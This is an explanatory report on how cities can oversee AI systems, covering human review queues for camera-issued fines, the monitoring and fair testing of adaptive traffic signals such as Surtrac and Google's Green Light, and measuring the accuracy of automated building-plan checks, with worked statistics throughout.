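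A city can choose some cases for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a new camera route, a recent rule change or a sudden jump in flags on one street. It can also draw some at random. If the city in the example moved 1,000 of its 20,000 reviews to a random selection from the other 80,000 flags, it would directly stop about 87 fewer wrong decisions. But the random cases would include about a dozen errors from the faulty map, all in the same place. A reviewer with a correct map could notice the pattern, and the city could then cancel all 1,000 wrong fines caused by the faulty map.

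### Raising the catch rate

In the example, reviewers were assumed to catch 70% of the wrong flags they see. A city can try to raise this figure, but most ways of doing so leave less time for other cases.

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the system's. The EDPS recommends considering this for work that is not urgent, and says that some radiologists already do it. It describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. The study shows why an independent first judgement might help, but it did not test one. Sánchez suggests the same order for doctors and says the idea still needs testing.

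For camera fines, the city would have to mix in unflagged cases, as in an audit sample. Adding one for every four flagged cases means 25% more work. The city could instead ask reviewers a neutral question, such as what the driver is holding, before showing them the alleged offence. This would take less work but is untested.

**A second independent reader** can catch errors the first misses, but people tend to overlook the same things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which a second searcher usually missed the targets that the first had missed. If two people each catch 70% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). If the second catches only a fifth of what the first misses, the combined rate is 76%.

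Double reading also halves the number of cases that people can review. Suppose the least certain 10,000 flags contain 2,000 errors. Two fully independent readers would stop 1,820 of them, fewer than the 2,100 that single readers stop by covering 20,000 flags. Someone also has to settle their disagreements. A second reader therefore makes most sense where one mistake can do great harm, such as a decision to tow a car.

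When two people review the same case, the second should not see the first one's answer. The EDPS notes that a supervisor who checks a colleague's finished decision has more time to reflect, but two people who judge separately cannot influence each other.

**Planted cases.** A city can slip flags that it knows to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of real bags. At many European airports, screeners who miss too many of them must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

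Planted cases also make people slightly better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked volunteers to search for rare letters among similar ones. In an experiment with 81 people, the share of real targets they found rose from 68.7% to 74.4% when the researchers added planted ones. Most of the gain was for the letter they planted often, and the improvement for the letter they planted rarely was small enough to be due to chance. A city that plants only misread plates should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting drivers who are unloading.

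Planted cases take up time that could go to real ones. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues added 50 planted cases to every 250 real ones. At that rate, the reviewers in the example would give up about 3,300 of their 20,000 real reviews. If their catch rate rose from 70% to 76%, they would catch more wrong flags overall only if fewer than about 240 of the flags they no longer reviewed were wrong. Chen and Howe compared planted cases with double reading at an equal workload. In their more realistic experiment, planted cases led people to find more targets but also to raise more false alarms, with no convincing evidence that they got better at telling targets from non-targets.

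Far fewer planted cases are enough to measure the catch rate. With 300 of them, a city can estimate a rate near 70% to within about five percentage points, using 1.5% of its 20,000 reviews. The cases have to look real, because reviewers who recognise them will catch more than they normally would. At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the planted threats, but they judged 34% of the planted images to be flawed or unrealistic, such as one showing a gun lying on top of a small purse. The city must also make sure no planted case leads to a real fine.

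An officer sent to the car can see what the photograph leaves out, but at 15 minutes per visit, 1,000 hours allow only 4,000 visits. If 15% of the flags they check are wrong, as in the least certain fifth, officers can stop at most 600 wrong fines, compared with 2,100 for remote review. This is an argument for the Dutch hybrid review, in which officers visit only the doubtful cases.

Putting the missing facts on the reviewer's screen takes less work. A map of legal parking zones, the school calendar and the start date of enforcement on each route would have exposed several of the errors described earlier, and the city has to connect these sources only once.

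An explanation of the system's reasoning is different from information about the case, and it can make decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

**Rotation and time limits.** Attention fades during long periods of monitoring, so a city can limit how long anyone reviews without a change of task. If each person reviewed for four hours a day and handled objections for the rest, 40,000 cases at 30 seconds each would need 84 reviewers instead of 48. The extra cost is lower than it looks if the city needs staff to handle objections anyway. A minimum time per case seems less useful, since reviewers need a reason to use the time as well as enough of it. Becker et al. and Chen and Howe summarise earlier experiments in which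 forcing people to wait before answering, or to search for longer, did not stop them from missing rare targets.

**Authority to overrule.** Letting reviewers overrule the system takes hardly any working time, but managers have to accept the results, including lost revenue. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt programme matched tax and welfare records and sent people debt notices. Staff could override the system, but according to the EDPS, many processed notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also reports a 2025 study in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, even when nobody had told them to. Reviewers in a city that depends on income from fines might do the same. A city can reduce this pressure by judging reviewers on planted cases and audit results instead of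 the number of fines they approve.

### Systems that hand over uncertain cases

Machine-learning researchers have tried to automate the choice of which cases people review. Their methods, known as *learning to defer*, estimate whether the system or a person is more likely to be right about a case and assign the decision accordingly.

This can lead to a different choice from sending people the cases the system is least certain about. Suppose a plate is so blurred that the system has a 60% chance of reading it correctly and a person only 55%. Reviewing it would waste the person's time, and the city would do better to drop the flag. If a driver is holding something to one ear, the system may be right 80% of the time and a person 95%. A person should decide this case, even though the system is more certain about it than about the blurred plate.

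Most of these methods assume that people are equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their software counts the cases a person has already decided and uses a model in which accuracy rises a little at first, as the person warms up, and then falls. A difficult case may therefore go to a person early in the session but stay with the AI later. The researchers also set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that people receive. In tests on four collections of images, this approach was more accurate than four earlier methods when people decided the same share of cases.

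However, the people in these tests were simulated. In one collection, their accuracy started between 70% and 90% and could fall to between 40% and 50% within a session of at most 200 images. The simulation also made them equally likely to be wrong about easy and difficult images. The results show that counting workload can help if fatigue is strong and predictable, but they don't show that the method would work with real reviewers.

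Other recent research deals with limited staff. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns during operation which agents are good at which cases, while keeping each agent's workload within long-term limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) concerns language models and applies a penalty for handing over a case that depends on how busy the experts are. That software learns only from the cases it hands over, because it receives an expert's answer only for those. City camera systems would have the same difficulty, which is a form of the selective labels problem, and random reviews would reduce it.

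Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one and 29.6% for the other. These systems used language models to carry out tasks, so the figures do not apply to traffic cameras. But a similar gap at 40,000 cases a day would mean 3,840 extra reviews, or five more people at 30 seconds per case. A city choosing between suppliers should therefore compare both the accuracy of each system and the number of errors that remain after people have reviewed a given share of the flags.

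### When people get only the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a drawback of this approach in 1983. In the EDPS's summary of her argument, automation leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate. Reviewers who see only dented plates and ambiguous gestures may forget what an ordinary case looks like or be unable to keep up.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills they don't practise. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without it, they found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed. The doctors had also used AI assistance for the whole task, whereas a city reviewer would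 still decide difficult cases alone, which might preserve some skills better than others.

The risk of overload is easier to calculate. Hovda and colleagues expect high-risk mammograms to take longer to read than low-risk ones. If the least certain flags in the example take five minutes each instead of three, the 1,000 hours are enough for 12,000 reviews instead of 20,000. If errors are spread evenly among those flags, reviewers would stop 1,260 wrong decisions instead of 2,100. That is still more than the 700 they would stop with random selection, but a city that planned with the average review time would fall behind on its reviews.

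In four workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, though some also liked checking the tests that were easy to grade. The researchers did not test whether people would feel the same after months of this work.

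A mixed queue would address part of the objection. Its random cases help a city find errors the AI made with high confidence. They also let reviewers see what ordinary flags look like and give them easier work between difficult cases.

The number of difficult cases can also change suddenly. If snow covers many number plates, a system that hands over every flag below a fixed score may send reviewers three times the usual number. The city has to decide beforehand whether the extra flags wait, go out unreviewed or are dropped. Dropping the 20,000 least certain flags in the example would prevent 3,000 wrong fines, more than the reviewers would stop, but it would also let 17,000 offenders go. A city might accept that for parking fines on a snowy day, but not for reports of blocked fire exits.

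## How can adaptive traffic signals be overseen when nobody can approve each change?

Adaptive traffic signals adjust their green times as traffic changes. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for Pittsburgh, can revise its plan for a junction once a second. At the nine junctions of its first trial, that meant up to 32,400 revisions an hour, and each was out of date before an engineer could read it. People can therefore only oversee such a system "on the loop", monitoring it and intervening when needed, with separate hardware to stop the most dangerous faults. Measuring the results is the hardest part, because no single timing is right for everyone who uses a junction.

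### How Surtrac divides the green time

*SURTRAC* (2013), by the system's developers Smith, Barlow and colleagues, describes a calculation that starts with data from detectors, which were mostly video cameras in the trial. The detectors cover the stop line, the road leading up to it and the exits. A car that leaves one junction soon reaches the next, so the exit detectors also give the neighbouring junction early warning. Software groups the approaching cars into clusters, such as a queue or several cars travelling close together, and forecasts arrivals over the next two minutes.

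It then searches for the order of clusters with the least total delay. Suppose the main street has a green light and three cars are waiting on the side street. Ten cars are approaching on the main street and need 20 seconds to pass. The side-street cars need 6 seconds, and each switch between the streets takes 5 seconds. The table shows the total waiting time for all 13 cars.

| When the ten cars reach the junction | Total delay if they go first | Total delay if the side street goes first |
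|---|---|---|
| Now | 75 seconds | 175 seconds |
| In 12 seconds | 111 seconds | 55 seconds |

If the ten cars are already there, letting them go first makes the three side-street cars wait 25 seconds each. If the ten cars are still 12 seconds away, the side street can clear first, and they wait only 4 seconds each.

Real junctions have more directions and clusters, so the software discards most of the possible orders early. It sends the start of the best schedule to the signal controller, which switches the lights, and then recalculates with new data.

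The junctions coordinate without a central computer. Each sends its neighbours a forecast of the cars it is about to release, and the neighbours add it to their own forecasts. The software can also change a light early if a queue is likely to fill a short street and block the junction behind it.

### Timings that engineers can approve

Google's Green Light proposes new signal timings, and engineers apply them. It uses anonymised movement data from phones to work out how a junction's signals currently run, then suggests small changes, such as moving five seconds of green from one direction to another. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, says the city has applied these suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions since 2024. At that pace, an engineer has time to consider each suggestion.

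Engineers can catch mistakes that the phone data do not reveal. Green Light sometimes gets the signal sequence wrong at complicated junctions. It may also suggest a longer signal cycle near a railway station, which helps cars but makes pedestrians wait, even though most people there are on foot. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored the suggestions because they had timed the signals to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential streets.

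However, Boston reversed the signal changes at about a third of the locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse, even though engineers had accepted every one of those changes beforehand. Even where a person can approve each timing, a city still has to measure what happens afterwards.

### Limits, monitors and fallback plans

Surtrac operates the lights through a controller, which still enforces a minimum and maximum length for each green light and a safe transition between them. Engineers can use the minimum to protect pedestrians. Boston gives people at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot (14-metre) street, however much traffic is waiting.

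Other times have to stay fixed. The MUTCD, the US rulebook for road signs and signals, prohibits changing the length of the yellow light from one cycle to the next within the same timing plan (*Steady stop and go operation of traffic control signals*). It also prohibits a system from shortening the red clearance, the brief period when all directions have a red light so that the junction can empty. The Delaware Administrative Code contains the same rule. The Federal Highway Administration warns that some drivers cannot stop in time if the yellow is too short, and others treat it as extra green if it is too long.

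These limits protect people only if engineers choose them well. Surtrac's developers lengthened the maximum green times at the trial junctions to give the system more flexibility. A longer maximum for one street can mean a longer red for another, so a city should approve the new limits itself rather than leave them to the supplier.

A separate device, the *conflict monitor*, guards against the worst fault, a green light for two streams of traffic that would collide. The Mid-America Regional Council's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) explains that the monitor then overrides the controller and makes all the signals flash. It does not depend on the traffic forecast, so it works even if the AI software fails completely. Wisconsin Department of Transportation rules also require an independent flasher and a manual switch at each junction, and the flashing must continue even if someone removes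 the controller. In Texas, all directions should flash red after a malfunction, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*.

The monitor cannot detect every dangerous signal. Strong winds or a crash can turn a signal head so that drivers on the wrong street see its green light, according to Jefferson County, Colorado's *Knowledge Base*. The electronics may still be working perfectly, so somebody has to look at the junction or respond to a call from the public.

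Less dangerous failures call for a *fallback plan*, which keeps the signals running without the adaptive software. Under the Federal Highway Administration's model requirements, an adaptive system returns to a timetable, or to simple control of each junction separately, when equipment, communications or important detectors fail. Before that, if data from a neighbouring junction stop arriving, Surtrac can use recent data for about 20 seconds, after which it estimates arrivals from the flow at the stop line. In a longer failure, it can use default green times.

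A fallback only starts if the system detects the failure. A dirty camera that reports no cars may look the same to the system as a working camera on an empty street. In Boston, some of Green Light's suggestions resulted from broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signal plans, which suggests that such faults can go unnoticed in ordinary operation. The fallback plan also needs regular updates, because a plan timed for last decade's traffic could cause long queues when the city has to use it.

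Finally, an operator in a control room can take over. In some areas, operators switch to a different signal plan after a crash or during roadworks. They can respond to events that show up on a screen, but they are unlikely to notice that drivers on one side street now wait 55 seconds instead of 30. No limit or monitor will stop this either, because every light stays within its permitted length and no two greens conflict.

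### What makes a timing good?

Engineers can't check a signal timing against a known right answer, because nobody can observe how the same traffic would have moved under a different timing. They instead compare measures such as average delay (the extra time compared with driving straight through), number of stops, queue length, and waiting times for pedestrians and buses.

A traffic signal system can improve one measure of performance and worsen another. In a hypothetical example, new software minimises the average delay per vehicle at one junction.

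| Road users in an hour | Average wait before | Average wait after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 cars on the main street | 20 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 150 cars on the side street | 30 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 600 pedestrians | 35 seconds | 50 seconds |

The average delay per vehicle falls by a fifth, from 21.1 to 16.8 seconds. But if each car carries 1.2 people on average, people's total waiting time rises by 4%. The city would notice this rise only if it counted pedestrians.

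Signal controllers usually record when a pedestrian first presses the button but not how many people are waiting (Levinson, 2026, *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*). The software therefore cannot distinguish one person from a crowd of fifty.

In *Whose time do traffic signals save?*, Levinson (2026) estimated that pedestrians at 168 junctions in Sydney would wait an average of 39.8 seconds per crossing if they all obeyed the signal, compared with 10.4 seconds per vehicle. Many do not obey it, so their actual average is 29.8 seconds. He also calculated that if the signals at 95 junctions aimed to let pedestrians cross within 30 seconds of the first button press, pedestrians would save 440 hours but vehicles would lose 886.

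Whether the change is an improvement depends on how the city values people's time. With 1.2 people per vehicle, it is worthwhile only if a minute of a pedestrian's waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as a minute in a car. Levinson's earlier article in The Conversation, *How traffic signals favour cars and discourage walking*, called for signal software to give pedestrians' time equal or greater weight, but equal weight would not justify this change. A city might still want it, for instance because pedestrians stand in the rain or because long waits tempt them to cross on red, but that is a political choice the software cannot make.

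City officials can put such a choice into practice by changing a limit. In January 2018, Sydney's transport authority cut the maximum signal cycle in the city centre from 110 to 90 seconds. During three months of monitoring, pedestrian waits were up to 40% shorter on some streets, according to *Green Lights More Often* by the campaign group Better Streets. The group took the figures from the authority's own documents, obtained through an information request.

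Averages also hide delays to rare but important users, since one delayed ambulance barely changes the average for 10,000 vehicles. The Federal Highway Administration's model documents (2012) therefore treat priority for ambulances, trains and buses as separate functions. A city should also measure each of these separately, along with the longest waits on each side street.

### The trouble with before-and-after tests

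The usual way to test new signals is to compare traffic before and after the switch. In the first Surtrac trial, the developers drove the 12 busiest routes through the nine junctions in March 2012 under the old control, and again in June under Surtrac. They made 13 runs in each month. Travel times fell by 26% on average and waiting times by 41%.

These are large improvements, but the test cannot show how much of them came from Surtrac. Volumes were about 5% higher in June than in March, which should have made Surtrac's task harder, but weather, roadworks or school timetables could also have changed traffic between the two months.

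The old signals were also fairly easy to improve on. One of the nine junctions had a single fixed plan with no coordination. The other eight had plans from early 2011 that engineers had optimised only for the rush hours, and redevelopment was changing the neighbourhood's traffic. New ordinary timings might have achieved part of the gain at much lower cost.

The developers chose to measure cars on the busiest routes and not pedestrians or quiet side streets. Around midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved, but only eight did in each of the other three periods. The reported 21% cut in emissions comes from a formula for fuel consumption, not from air measurements.

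A short test can also make a chance difference look like an improvement. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) reports a field test of a new version of Surtrac at 23 junctions. The developers ran the existing version during the evening rush hour on three weekdays in July 2016, and the new one on three weekdays the following week. Average queues were 15% shorter with the new version. But if queues normally vary by about 10% from day to day (the standard deviation), the difference between two three-day averages has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so a 15% change could easily be due to chance.

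### Alternating days

A better test alternates between the old and new signal control each working day. If the old system runs on the first Monday, the new one runs on the second, because each week has five working days, an odd number. After two weeks, each system has run once on every weekday.

Suppose the new signals have no effect, but average delay falls from 40 to 32 seconds when the school holidays begin. A before-and-after test that spanned this date would show a 20% improvement. If the city instead alternated the old and new systems day by day, both would run before and during the holidays and average about 36 seconds.

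Eight weeks of this give 20 working days under each system. With the same 10% daily variation, the margin of error shrinks from 23 points to about 6, so a 15% improvement would be easy to detect. The city should choose its measures before the test starts and include pedestrians, buses and side streets. It should also measure the junctions just outside the test area, because traffic that moves faster inside the area may then join a longer queue there.

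Switching is fairly easy with Surtrac because the trial version stored its settings separately and left the original ones in the controller. Staff should switch at night, when few cars are waiting.

Alternating the old and new signals by day does not show how drivers respond to a lasting change. If a road becomes faster for good, some drivers will start using it, and the extra traffic may use up part of the gain. Drivers do not change their route for a signal that will be different again the next day. To detect this effect, a city can alternate by month after the daily test, or keep measuring for a year and compare the results with similar junctions that still have the old signals.

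### What the published results are worth

Surtrac's developers did much of the published testing themselves. Barlow, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Real-Time Traffic Control for Urban Environments*, found similar improvements at nine more junctions. The U.S. Department of Transportation cites 40% less waiting and 20% lower emissions from the first trial, but these are the developers' figures, not results from a second test.

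Researchers outside the Surtrac team later compared traffic at 23 Pittsburgh junctions with the system on and off, although the developers helped them collect data. With it on, cars stopped less often, and westbound journeys on the two main streets were faster in both rush hours. But westbound traffic on one of those streets was significantly slower around midday. Surtrac probably helps drivers, but the benefit depends on the street and the time of day.

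The reported benefits of Green Light depend on who selected the figures. Google, in *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, cites a potential for "up to" 30% fewer stops. The City of Boston highlighted two places where delay fell by 21% and 24%, but the average across all of Boston's modified junctions was 13%, according to Franklin-Hodge. The average is the most useful of these figures for a city deciding whether to join.

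Even the 13% may be too high. Google's system measures the effect of each change and recommends whether to keep it, so the supplier is assessing its own product. Keeping only the changes that look successful can also exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a city made 300 changes that had no effect, and random variation in the measurements had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If it kept the 200 with the best results, they would appear to have cut delay by more than 5% on average. Franklin-Hodge does not say whether Boston's average includes the changes that the city reversed. A city can avoid this exaggeration by using new data to remeasure the changes it keeps.

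A recent claim from China is harder to assess. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reports that speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 junctions after AI signals went into use. The article gives no test dates or comparison group. It compares the AI with signals that keep the same timing all day. If those junctions used to work that way, an ordinary timetable with separate rush-hour plans might also have helped.

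Vancouver could produce better evidence. Its Green Light pilot began on 17 July 2026 and runs until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. In that time, the city could alternate old and new signal timings at some junctions and publish the results for pedestrians and buses as well as cars.

### Why crash counts take too long

None of these tests shows whether the new signals are safe. Counting crashes at any one junction won't show it either, because serious crashes are too rare. If a junction averages four injury crashes a year and they happen independently of each other, chance alone will produce anywhere from one to eight crashes in 96% of years.

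A city might decide to investigate any junction that has eight or more crashes in its first year with new signals. The table shows how often this would happen.

| True average with the new signals | Chance of eight or more crashes in a year |
|---|---|
| 4 (no change) | 5% |
| 5 (a quarter more) | 13% |
| 8 (twice as many) | 55% |

If the new signals doubled the crash rate, the city would have only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting the change within a year. It would almost certainly miss a 25% increase. Improvements are just as hard to prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from four crashes a year to three, the city would need about 55 years of data under each system. It could instead study 55 similar junctions for one year before and one year after the change, but this would again have the faults of a before-and-after test.

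One of these faults is especially misleading for crashes, because cities tend to improve junctions that have just had a bad year. If a junction that averages four crashes a year happens to have eight, it will probably have fewer the next year whatever the city does, and people will credit the new signals with the drop.

Counting *near misses* gives an answer sooner than counting injury crashes because near misses are much more common. Video software can measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, and the city might count every gap under 1.5 seconds as a near miss. If a junction has 40 near misses a week, about six weeks under each system are enough to detect a fall of a quarter, compared with 55 years for injury crashes. The city can also alternate the two systems by day during those weeks. It will need somewhat more time if near misses vary a lot from day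 to day.

Some near misses are much more dangerous than others. A car that turns slowly just behind a pedestrian and a car that runs a red light at high speed may both leave a gap of one second, but the speeding car is far more likely to kill someone. If new signals prevent 20 of the slow cases and add five of the fast ones, the total falls, but the junction may become more dangerous. A city should therefore count near misses separately by speed and type of road user. It should also check a random sample of the video by hand, because the software that detects near misses is another narrow system that makes errors.

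## How can a city verify AI checks of building plans?

A city can verify an automated plan check by running it on plans whose defects its examiners already know. Seattle did something similar in 2025, and its examiners disagreed with the software on about one in twelve checks. Austin, Los Angeles and Honolulu use similar software but do not appear to have published how often it is wrong.

### From a drawing to a pass or a fail

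The applicant usually uploads a PDF, and the software has to find the walls, doors, rooms, labels and dimensions in it. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (Gautam, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because many plans are scans or flat images, and architects use different symbols and drawing conventions. The software then turns what it finds into structured data, such as a list of rooms with their sizes, and compares the data with the rules.

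Los Angeles County uses such checks on plans to rebuild homes that burned in the 2025 fires. For like-for-like rebuilding, the software compares the new building's height with the old height plus 10%, according to Los Angeles County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). If the old house was 20 feet tall, a 21-foot replacement passes and a 23-foot one fails. Checking window area is harder because the software has to read the rooms from the floor plan and the windows from the elevations, which are drawings of the outside walls. A mistake in reading either drawing can change the result.

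A plan may also lack a dimension, or the scan may be too poor to read. The software then needs a third result besides pass and fail, "unclear", because otherwise it has to guess. One architect in Seattle worried about projects that obviously comply but fail because the software cannot find the evidence. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes a cautious design for checking the simple rule that a site plan must have a north arrow and a valid scale. The software marks what it found on the drawing, and a planning officer confirms or overrides each finding.

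General-purpose AI models read the text on drawings much better than the symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from late 2025. It included 192 questions about 21 drawings, and the models correctly answered up to 95% of those about text. When they had to count the doors and windows on 120 floor plans, they often got the exact number on only 40% to 55% of the plans. This standard is strict because one missed window makes the count wrong, and newer models or specialised software may do better. But the researchers chose clear, legible drawings, which a city can't expect from every applicant.

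### Coded rules and language models

A programmer can write a rule as a comparison, such as whether the setback is at least three metres. A coded rule always gives the same result for the same measurements, and an examiner can see how it produced that result. It goes wrong if the measurement is wrong, the programmer misunderstood the rule, or an exception is missing. In Seattle, the software requested a land survey on four projects that city staff had exempted. One site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

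A language model can instead read the text of the building code and check the plan against it. This helps with rules that are vaguely worded or that nobody has programmed, but the model may misinterpret a provision or give a different answer when the check is repeated. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) combined a program for energy rules with language models that read the provisions, and found that smaller models gave inconsistent results or failed. Kondratenko and colleagues conclude from earlier research that language models can turn regulations into rules a computer can apply, but not reliably enough to make decisions on their own.

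Gautam and colleagues propose having a language model write the coded rules and ordinary software apply them. City staff could inspect each rule before using it, but if they missed a mistake, the software would repeat it on every plan. The proposed system is designed for apartment buildings and has not been tested.

Austin and Seattle say their software uses coded rules. These rules prevent it from inventing a requirement, but it can still misread a drawing. A city therefore has to test the whole process, from the uploaded PDF to the final result, even if every rule is correct.

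### What Austin, Los Angeles and Honolulu have published

Austin's Pre-Check, supplied by the company Archistar, is for people who plan to build one to three new homes. They can upload their drawings before applying for a permit and usually receive a report within one business day. The report covers zoning rules such as height, setbacks and how much of the plot hard surfaces may cover. Pre-Check is optional, and city staff make the final decision.

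The City of Austin's *Residential Plan Review Pre-Check Tool* says the tool's reports were "highly accurate" in beta testing and that staff needed half as much time for zoning reviews in preliminary tests. It does not give an accuracy figure or the number of plans tested. When the city announced the contract in October 2024, it called its three-month pilot successful but gave no results. It also announced a second pilot, with the International Code Council, to check plans against the building code.

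Los Angeles received Archistar's software through a partnership with the state and philanthropic donors. The city invited people rebuilding in Pacific Palisades to submit their plans before formally applying, according to the Mayor's Office announcement *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*. Those plans would help train the software, so the city could not also use them to test it fairly. The city's building department still checks every application, and the announcement includes no test results.

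In Los Angeles County, a planner reviews each report. The software cannot yet check structural plans, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. In a public presentation in March 2026, the public works department included the question of how it was checking the program's accuracy, but the slides contain no figures. Archistar claimed in its part of the presentation that some cities, which it did not name, already let the software approve plans without any technical review.

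Since 1 September 2026, Honolulu has required the use of Clariti's CivCheck for most new homes, additions and alterations, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). City staff still carry out the official review afterwards. The department's *Getting Started With CivCheck* reports that applications prepared with CivCheck reached a decision in 32.5 days on average, compared with 73 days for others, and that corrections per permit fell from 23.5 to 7.7.

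Neither figure measures accuracy. People who chose to use CivCheck while it was voluntary may have prepared better applications anyway. Newsday reports that Honolulu's median waiting time also fell, from four months to 2.5, after the city introduced other new permit software. Corrections may have fallen because the plans improved, or because examiners looked less closely at plans that had already passed CivCheck. The city would have to re-examine some of those plans to find out.

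Denver's goal for its new plan review software has a similar weakness. The city accepts about 37% of applications in the first round and wants to raise this to 80%, according to Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. The rate could rise because applications improve or because reviews miss more defects. One council member voted against the contract of about $4.6 million, partly because she doubted the accuracy of AI systems.

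### What Seattle measured

Seattle tested CivCheck between March and October 2025 and published the results in its *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. The first test covered checks for completeness, such as whether an application includes every required document. City staff had already screened 29 applications and given 90 reasons for rejecting them. CivCheck's 34 checks covered 55 of those reasons, and the software found 48 of the 55, or 87%.

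It therefore found only 53% of all 90 problems. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) points out that coverage matters as much as accuracy, because applicants avoid a round of review only if they fix every problem beforehand. The city estimates that screening could become 46 days faster if the software covered all the intake checks, or about 25 days faster with the 34 checks tested. Both figures come from a model and assume that applicants fix everything the software finds.

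The second test concerned compliance with the zoning and building codes. It included 57 applications and 1,262 checks.

| Result | Share of checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Software and examiner agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| Software passed the item, examiner required a correction | 6.4% | 81 |
| Software failed the item, examiner approved it | 1.9% | 24 |

The second row contains wrong passes (missed cases), and the third contains wrong fails (false positives). The city's report calls wrong passes "false positives" because it treats a pass as the positive result. Anyone comparing suppliers should check how each one uses the term.

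Wrong passes were more than three times as common as wrong fails. The 6.4% figure understates how often the software misses defects, because it includes all the items that had no defect to miss. The city does not report how many corrections the examiners required on the checked items. If they required 400, the software missed about 20% of them, and if they required 200, it missed about 40%.

The test had other weaknesses. CivCheck adjusted its checks during the test, so the 91.7% combines results from before and after the changes. Examiners did their normal review first, which is the right order. But they then saw the software's results, which may have influenced some final decisions. They commented on only 86 checks, and the city took their silence on the rest as agreement. But the final decisions differed from the software's results about 105 times, so examiners must have disagreed at least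 19 times without commenting.

Seattle's results also cover only part of what CivCheck is said to do. The Florida League of Cities' *Buyers Guide AI Tools for Building Permitting* (2026) describes it as screening zoning, building, fire, accessibility, plumbing and structural requirements. Seattle tested 67 compliance checks on small residential buildings, only two of which it listed as structural. The city recommends limiting its next trial to completeness checks.

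### The 80% figure from Titusville

A reported accuracy of about 80% in Titusville, Florida, is much harder to interpret. Axios' *How Florida cities are using AI to streamline building permits* (2026) confirms that the city uses SwiftGov, a Swiftbuild.ai product. Chen (2026) reports the accuracy figure in a blog post, *Your City's AI Checked 250 Building Code Rules*, and attributes it to the city's announcement of a contract extension after a pilot with 132 projects. The announcement does not seem to be online, and Chen does not explain what the city counted.

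The published 80% figure is ambiguous. Chen takes it to mean that the software got one in five rules wrong. With about 250 rules checked per review, that would be about 50 wrong results per project. But the figure could also be the share of known defects that the software found, in which case it would have missed two on a plan with ten defects.

Chen calls the figure self-reported, and no independent accuracy audit of the Titusville system appears to be public. She also writes that no other American city had published an accuracy figure, but Seattle published its results that same month. Swiftbuild.ai claims about 93% accuracy in Jacksonville, according to News4JAX's *Can AI make housing more affordable?* (2026). We can't say that the software works better in Jacksonville than in Titusville without knowing what each figure measures.

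### Why 98% accuracy is not enough

Small error rates add up over the many checks on one plan, as they do over the characters of a number plate. If each check is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the chance that all *n* checks on a plan are right is

*p*ⁿ

For 40 checks at 98% each, this is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. More than half of the plans would have at least one error.

| Accuracy of each check | Plans without any error, 40 checks | Plans without any error, 250 checks |
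|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 96% | 78% |
| 99% | 67% | 8% |
| 98% | 45% | 0.6% |
| 92% | 4% | almost none |

Seattle's software ran about 22 checks per application. At 91.7% accuracy, only about 15% of applications would have had no error.

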